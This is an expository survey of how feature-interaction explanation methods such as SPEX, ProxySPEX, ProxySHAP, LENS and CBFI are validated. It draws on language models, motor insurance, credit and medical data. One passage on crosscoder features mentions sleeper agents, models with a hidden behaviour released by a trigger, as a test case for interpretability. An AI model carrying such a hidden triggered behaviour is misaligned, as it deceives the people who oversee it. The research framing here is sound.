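HotpotQA comes closer to an answer key, because people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. For the ten strongest interactions, Kang and colleagues calculated the average share of sentences that people had marked. At every number of model calls, SPEX did better than two methods that score all groups of up to three sentences. But an interaction containing only one marked sentence would get full marks, so the measure does not require the right combination. The marked sentences are also those a reader needs, but the model might answer from memory.

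Researchers can also check SPEX's scores by changing the input. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and pulling the lever has no benefit. A small Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned negative effects on the correct answer to many words in the problem's last sentence, which is about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence contains a reason for the correct answer. This confirms the sentence's overall effect but not the particular interactions within it.

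### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with trees

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of model calls by also assuming that if a large group of variables interacts strongly, so do its smaller subgroups. They checked this on 20 examples from each of two tasks, using coefficients that SPEX had found. For the strongest groups, an average of more than 80% of the subgroups with one fewer variable were also among the strongest.

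ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, records the model's outputs, and trains boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. Butler and colleagues report the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for film reviews and fivefold for image captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

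They also tested boosted trees on two synthetic functions with known coefficients. The first contained ten random groups of five variables and all their subgroups, and boosted trees predicted it better than a linear model, a random forest or a neural network. The second contained only the ten groups of five, and boosted trees predicted it poorly.

No single split helps, as with REPID on the sign-flip rule with values of −1 and 1. SPEX can decode a large group without first finding its subgroups. The running example suits trees better because all of its subgroups have nonzero coefficients.

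Although the answer key was available for both functions, Butler and colleagues measured R² and not the share of groups recovered.

### Comparing estimates with exact scores

The interactions in a tree proxy may differ from those in the model it approximates. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) correct for this with ProxySHAP, described in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. The method calculates the trees' interactions exactly, estimates the interactions in the trees' errors by sampling, and adds the two. The sum is valid because these scores satisfy the additivity axiom.

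This approach allows a stricter test. For models with up to 25 variables, Thies and colleagues could calculate the exact scores by running the model on every subset of variables. For some larger models, such as tree ensembles, they calculated them from the model's structure. They measured error as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared exact scores, so a method that returned zero for every pair would get 1. Across a benchmark of 54 data sets of tables, images, text and molecules, they report that their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the main regression-based method, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models explained for tables were boosted trees, which favours a tree proxy, but the advantage remained for neural networks.

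The correction can also make the estimates worse. The upper bound on its variance grows with nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of model calls, where n is the number of variables and k is the group size. With 1,000 words, nᵏ⁻¹ is 1,000 for pairs and a million for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 variables, so the version for long texts usually has to rely on the trees alone.

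These tests show recovery of a score, but even an accurate score may not reveal the underlying rule. A perfect estimate of the Shapley interaction index would still give zero to every pair in the majority vote described earlier. For CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption, Thies and colleagues had no exact scores to compare with, so they checked how well the explanations predicted the effect of adding or removing words and parts of the image. The correction did not improve these predictions and took about ten times as long.

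### Variables inside the network

The same methods can treat parts of a network as variables. Butler and colleagues studied *attention heads*, the components of a language model that move information between words. They took three layers of a Llama model at a time, with 96 heads in total, and switched off random subsets of the heads 5,000 times, measuring accuracy on 120 history questions each time. They used the interactions estimated from these results to decide which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen by a linear model or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. This shows that the interactions are useful for pruning, but not whether they are correct, because nobody knows which heads truly interact.

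*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) scores interactions between smaller units. A *crosscoder* is a network that learns to describe the activity in several layers of a model as a combination of a few active *features*, which ideally correspond to recognizable concepts. Several features can contribute to the input of the same neuron. For each neuron and each input, the paper finds the feature with the largest contribution. The score for its interaction with any other feature is the size of that other feature's contribution multiplied by the strength of the neuron's output weights.

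This score is an upper limit on an error, and it can be positive even when the features do not interact. If two features contribute 3 and 1 to a ReLU neuron, the second difference is 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the neuron adds them. The score is still 1 times the output weight, because it measures how much a description with one feature per neuron omits, whether or not the omitted part is additive.

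That makes it useful for training crosscoders with simpler descriptions, though the results here are again about prediction. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the largest feature normally supplied about 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Penalizing the other contributions raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity almost as well. When only the largest feature at each neuron was kept in the middle layer, one penalized crosscoder retained 63% of the performance of its full description, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder.

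*Interactions between crosscoder features* also groups features by their interaction scores and reports that the groups are meaningful. With no known interactions to compare them with, someone has to judge whether the features in a group belong together. But features can interact without having related meanings, and vice versa. The paper's early results on *sleeper agents*, models with a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, offer a better starting point for a test of recovery. The designer knows the trigger, so one could check whether the features that represent it interact with those that produce the hidden behaviour.

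## What pair scores show on real data

Nobody knows which pairs interact in the process that generated a real dataset, so researchers can't calculate precision at k or the false discovery proportion. They rely on weaker checks. They compare the pairs with earlier findings, test whether the pairs improve predictions, remove highly ranked variables to see how the output changes, or ask whether an explanation contains anything that single-variable scores lack.

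### Pairs that actuaries had already found

Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies. LENS keeps a pair of variables only if a second model reproduces its interaction. Boosted trees predicted the number of claims from nine variables, which form 36 pairs. Gao and Sun used LENS to measure the interactions in the logarithm of the claim rate. They repeated the procedure on five random splits of the data.

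Eleven pairs were listed in at least four splits. They include all five pairs that Schelldorfer and Wüthrich reported in 2019, and all five that Havrylenko and Heger found with boosted trees in 2024. Two pairs appear in both studies, so eight of the eleven were already known. A random choice of eleven pairs would include all eight known ones about once in 180,000 tries.

The table shows some of the pairs. *Bonus-malus* is a rating based on a driver's past claims.

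| Pair | Mean rank by strength | Mean share reproduced | Splits that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and brand | 1.0 | 90% | 5 |
| Driver age and bonus-malus | 2.2 | 62% | 5 |
| Vehicle age and region | 4.6 | 10% | 0 |
| Bonus-malus and region | 5.4 | 20% | 1 |
| Vehicle age and fuel | 11.4 | 96% | 5 |
| Vehicle brand and fuel | 20.0 | 99% | 5 |

Ranking the pairs by strength would have produced a different list. The pair of vehicle age and region was among the five strongest in four splits, but the second model never reproduced more than 21% of its pattern. In the split that Gao and Sun examine closely, most of this interaction concerned new cars. Each model had learned a separate correction for every region from a few hundred to a few thousand new cars. The two models' corrections were similar in size but disagreed in most regions.

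The strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand, comes mainly from new cars of a brand coded B12. In the raw data, these cars have 0.45 claims per policy-year. Older cars of the same brand have only 0.08, and new cars of other brands have between 0.10 and 0.19. Anyone can check these rates without a model, so they are better evidence than a score. The pattern could come from the cars, their drivers or the way the insurer recorded the policies, and the rates don't show which.

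The agreement with actuaries is weaker evidence than the odds of 1 in 180,000 imply, because the actuaries also found their pairs by fitting models to these data. A quirk of this portfolio could appear in all three studies. The agreement also depends on which results we count. Havrylenko and Heger's neural network gave high ranks to pairs that combine region with vehicle age or bonus-malus, and their selection procedure recommended pairing bonus-malus with region, a pair LENS kept only once. This check can show that a method finds what others have found, but not whether the three additional pairs are discoveries or mistakes.

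### Better predictions

To measure usefulness, Gao and Sun started with an additive model, added the interaction table of each kept pair multiplied by a fitted coefficient, and measured prediction error on held-out data. Besides the insurance policies, they used two credit data sets, HELOC (10,459 loan applications) and UCI credit (30,000 card holders). Lower errors are better, and the average number of pairs is in brackets.

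| Model | Motor insurance | HELOC | UCI credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.3128 | 0.5508 | 0.4312 |
| Additive, with the LENS pairs | 0.3095 (12) | 0.5508 (2) | 0.4303 (5) |
| Additive, with all pairs | 0.3091 (36) | 0.5915 (253) | 0.4421 (253) |
| Boosted trees | 0.3055 | 0.5633 | 0.4325 |

On the insurance data, the 12 pairs achieve 90% of the improvement from all 36. The full improvement is small, about 1% of the error, and closes only half of the gap to the boosted trees. The rest of the gap may come from interactions among three or more variables, or from shapes that the fixed tables don't capture.

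The comparison with the 12 strongest pairs is more informative because the lists have the same length. Those pairs achieved only 71% of the improvement and did worse than the LENS list in every split. Replication helped most when data were scarce. With 20,000 policies per model, the boosted trees predicted worse than the additive model, but an additive model with six or seven of their replicated interactions predicted better than both.

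However, prediction error is a poor guide to how many pairs to keep. On the insurance data, the additive model with all 36 pairs has the lowest error, and a looser rule that keeps about 22 pairs also does slightly better than LENS. A proxy pair, in which a correlated copy replaces one variable of a true pair, can also lower the error.

In the credit data, by contrast, there is little interaction to find. The boosted trees are no better than the additive model on either data set, and adding all 253 pairs makes predictions clearly worse. Adding LENS's short lists of pairs does not make predictions worse, but the lists change from split to split. On average, the lists from two splits shared only 5% of their combined pairs for HELOC and 21% for UCI credit. The only pair that appeared in every split was the latest repayment status and the latest bill in the UCI data. Using the strongest pairs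 instead of the replicated ones also gave practically the same error, so these results provide little evidence for any particular pair.

Pairs can also help change a decision. *Actionable CBFI* (Oh, 2026) looks for the fewest changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one, given an assumed causal model of the variables. The method tries single changes first and considers pairs only if no single change is enough. It ranks pairs by the best result a joint change can reach, because an average can hide a useful combination. For example, if the log-odds of a refusal contain −x₁·x₂ and an applicant has zero for both variables, raising both helps, but the effects of random increases and decreases cancel out.

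In 6,657 cases from credit, health and education, the method recommended an average of 1.10 changes per case, compared with 1.38 for an untargeted search, but its individual changes were larger. An average of 1.10 means that at most about a tenth of the recommendations combined several changes, so most cases did not need pairs.

### Why deletion tests don't test pairs

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked variables with background values, one after another, and measures how much the output changes. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh ran this test on random forests for two data sets. One contains chemical measurements and quality grades for 1,359 red wines, and the other the medical insurance charges of 1,338 people. Oh compared CBFI with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions near the row being explained. Each figure is the average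 change across 50 rows and different numbers of removed variables.

| Ranking | Wine, probability of the predicted grade | Insurance, predicted charge |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.155 | $8,027 |
| LIME | 0.148 | $7,971 |
| CBFI, in-context effect | 0.146 | $8,113 |
| CBFI, standalone effect only | 0.145 | $7,916 |
| Random | 0.097 | $5,075 |

All the methods beat a random ranking, so the test can show that a method finds influential variables. But their results hardly differ from each other, even for the ranking by standalone effects, which leaves out interactions.

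This is because the output after a deletion depends only on which variables have been removed. In the running example at (1,1,1), removing x₁ lowers the mean output from 4 to 2, and removing x₂ as well lowers it to 1. Removing x₂ first gives the same two numbers. An explanation with x₁ and x₂ as its strongest pair would therefore get the same result as one with no interaction between them, as long as both rank the single variables in the same order.

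Deleting whole pairs would not solve the problem. The fall in output when both variables are removed equals the sum of their separate falls minus the second difference, or 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 here. A positive interaction therefore makes the joint fall smaller than that sum, and a test that favoured the largest falls would favour pairs with large individual effects.

Oh's *Beyond feature attribution* presents two deletion tests, each on a single row, as evidence that CBFI identifies interactions. In the insurance example, the prediction changed as soon as SHAP's first variable was removed, but only after the second removal when following CBFI's order. Oh interprets the delay as a sign that the two variables work as a pair. The delay could equally mean that CBFI put a less influential variable first. The averages over 50 rows show no comparable advantage for CBFI.

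### Equal Shapley values, different labels

Another test of an explanation is whether it adds information. Oh took 60 rows from each of four data sets and gave every variable in every row one of the six labels for how it acts, such as standalone or amplified. Oh then excluded inactive variables and uncertain labels, which left 812 of the 3,360 entries, and looked for pairs of entries from the same data set whose Shapley values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%.

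These near-equal entries had different labels in 45% of cases for insurance, 51% for wine and bicycle rentals, and 57% for California house prices. For example, alcohol had a Shapley value of 0.170 for one wine, where it was labelled "standalone", and 0.175 for another, where it was labelled "amplified" because the other variables strengthened its effect.

The most common label covers 47% of the entries, so two entries drawn at random would have different labels 55% to 71% of the time. Entries with nearly equal Shapley values differ only somewhat less often than that, so we can infer little about an entry's label from its Shapley value alone. But completely random labels would produce a similar result, so the test doesn't show that the labels are correct.

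Oh also trained a classifier to predict the label from Shapley-based scores. Using only the variable's own Shapley value, it was right 37% of the time, worse than always guessing the most common label. Adding the main effect and the interaction part raised accuracy to 76%, and adding the scores of all other variables raised it to 78%. The other variables' scores helped most in telling redundant variables from gated ones, where accuracy rose from 66% to 97%. So the labels add information to a single score, but a full set of Shapley scores already contains most of it. Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand a prediction.

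### Two accounts of smoking

Oh's two papers draw opposite conclusions about smoking from the same medical insurance data. *Beyond feature attribution* gives smoking a contribution of about $6,000, nearly all of it from interactions, and concludes that the model doesn't penalize smoking in itself. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* finds a mostly standalone effect, which averages about $18,800 for smokers.

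Both papers explain random forests, and ordinary differences between two forests could hardly explain the gap between $18,800 and almost nothing. The gap comes from the definition of a standalone effect. Oh attributes the near-zero result in an earlier version of the work to a rule that gave a variable standalone credit only if it alone predicted the outcome as accurately as the full model. The effect of any variable that failed this test could be counted as interaction.

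Such a rule can find interactions even in additive models. Suppose the charge is $3,000, plus $20,000 for smokers, plus $250 for each year of age above 20, and the model predicts this exactly. A 60-year-old smoker is charged $33,000. If we keep the smoking status but take the age from a 30-year-old non-smoker, the prediction is $25,500, which is $7,500 too low. If we keep only the age, the prediction is $13,000, which is $20,000 too low. Neither variable is sufficient alone, so the rule treats the case as an interaction. The revised definition subtracts the prediction for the background person, $5,500, from the $25,500, which gives the correct standalone effect of smoking, $20,000.

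*Beyond feature attribution* probably used the old rule, since Oh describes the paper's scores as parts of a reduction in error. The paper's printed formula for a main effect can't explain the result, because the same quantity has an average absolute value of $8,207 for smoking in the other paper.

The larger standalone effect and the correction appear in the fourth version of *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, dated 19 November. Oh first posted that paper in August 2026, before *Beyond feature attribution* on 27 October, but its fourth version is the more recent account and the better supported one.

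The interaction between smoking and body-mass index (BMI) is still substantial in the revised analysis. On average, it adds $7,198 to the charge for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more and subtracts $8,804 for smokers below 30. These amounts are relative to the average effect of smoking, so the negative value does not mean that smoking lowers the charge for thinner people. For example, if smoking adds $10,000 below a BMI of 30 and $30,000 above it, and half of the people are in each group, the average effect is $20,000 and the interaction is −$10,000 for the lower group and +$10,000 for the higher one. The estimate for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more comes from only seven people.

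The papers also disagree about pairs. The revised analysis puts smoking and BMI far ahead, with a mean score of $3,464 against $899 for age and number of children. *Beyond feature attribution* names age and smoking first among its strong connections. It suggests that an actuary could use the score to tell a client how much quitting would save "by neutralizing the synergy with age", but the score does not measure that saving.

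The wine data show the same reversal. *Beyond feature attribution* describes alcohol as pure interaction, but the standalone score in the revised analysis indicates that it acts mainly on its own. As further evidence, Oh notes that varying alcohol alone changes the probability of the predicted grade by 0.29 on average. This does not establish a standalone effect, because the calculation keeps the other variables at their actual values and would also give a large result for exclusive-or, where neither input has a standalone effect.

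### How replacement changes the ranking

All of these results use marginal replacement. Oh repeated the analysis with conditional replacement for 20 rows from each of six data sets, taking new values from the 20, 50 or 200 most similar rows. Kendall's τ between the marginal and conditional rankings was 0.80 to 0.82 for medical insurance but 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices. A τ of 0.47 means that the two rankings put about a quarter of variable pairs in opposite orders. Between 50% and 93% of the top three variables stayed the same.

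The largest changes affected strongly correlated variables, such as latitude and longitude or the measures of acidity in wine. For wine, the choice of replacement changed the ranking about as much as switching from CBFI to SHAP, which gave a τ of 0.53.

The overall share of interaction changed by at most 0.07, so this choice is unlikely to overturn a conclusion such as "this model relies heavily on interactions". However, the rankings are of single variables, and the total could stay stable even if different pairs produced it.

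### Equally accurate models with different interactions

Models can also predict about equally well while relying on interactions to different degrees. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, Oh's six types of model had accuracies between 87.8% and 89.3%, but the share of interaction ranged from 52% to 79%. These shares come from only ten rows per model.

A *Rashomon set* is the set of models that predict about as well as the best one. Correlation between variables is one reason its members can differ. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and take the values 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and x₁·x₂ give the same output on every row of the data, so measuring accuracy on such data cannot distinguish them, even though only the second contains an interaction.

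Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, search for models whose error stays within a chosen limit by multiplying the inputs of a trained model by different factors. Their pair score is the rise in error when both variables are replaced, minus the sum of the rises when each is replaced alone. They report the lowest and highest scores they find for each pair.

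The search was applied to a neural network that predicts reoffending for 7,214 defendants in Florida. For each of the five pairs that contain age, the range of interaction scores across the models it found included zero. The range for age and current charge, for instance, ran from −0.0026 to 0.0027. An analyst who explained only one of these models could therefore report a positive interaction, a negative one or none.

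These interactions are tiny, though. The search allowed the error to rise by up to 0.05, almost 19 times the largest of these scores, so sign changes are not surprising. When Li and colleagues retrained the network from different random starting points, the ranges were 85 to 206 times narrower. The results show that accuracy does not determine the sign of a weak interaction, but not that a strong one could disappear as easily.

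Li and colleagues trained a network on data from a known function, one of those that Tsang and colleagues had used for Archipelago. Neural Interaction Detection recovered the true pairs from this network with an AUROC of only 0.56, although part of that failure may come from the detection method. The search then found models in which the missed pairs interacted, but it also found models in which a false pair did, which shows a limit of the search itself.

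Finding an interaction in one accurate model is weak evidence for that interaction. A score well away from zero in every accurate model would be stronger evidence. LENS checks for something similar on the French insurance data, but compares only two models at a time, both from the same learning algorithm.
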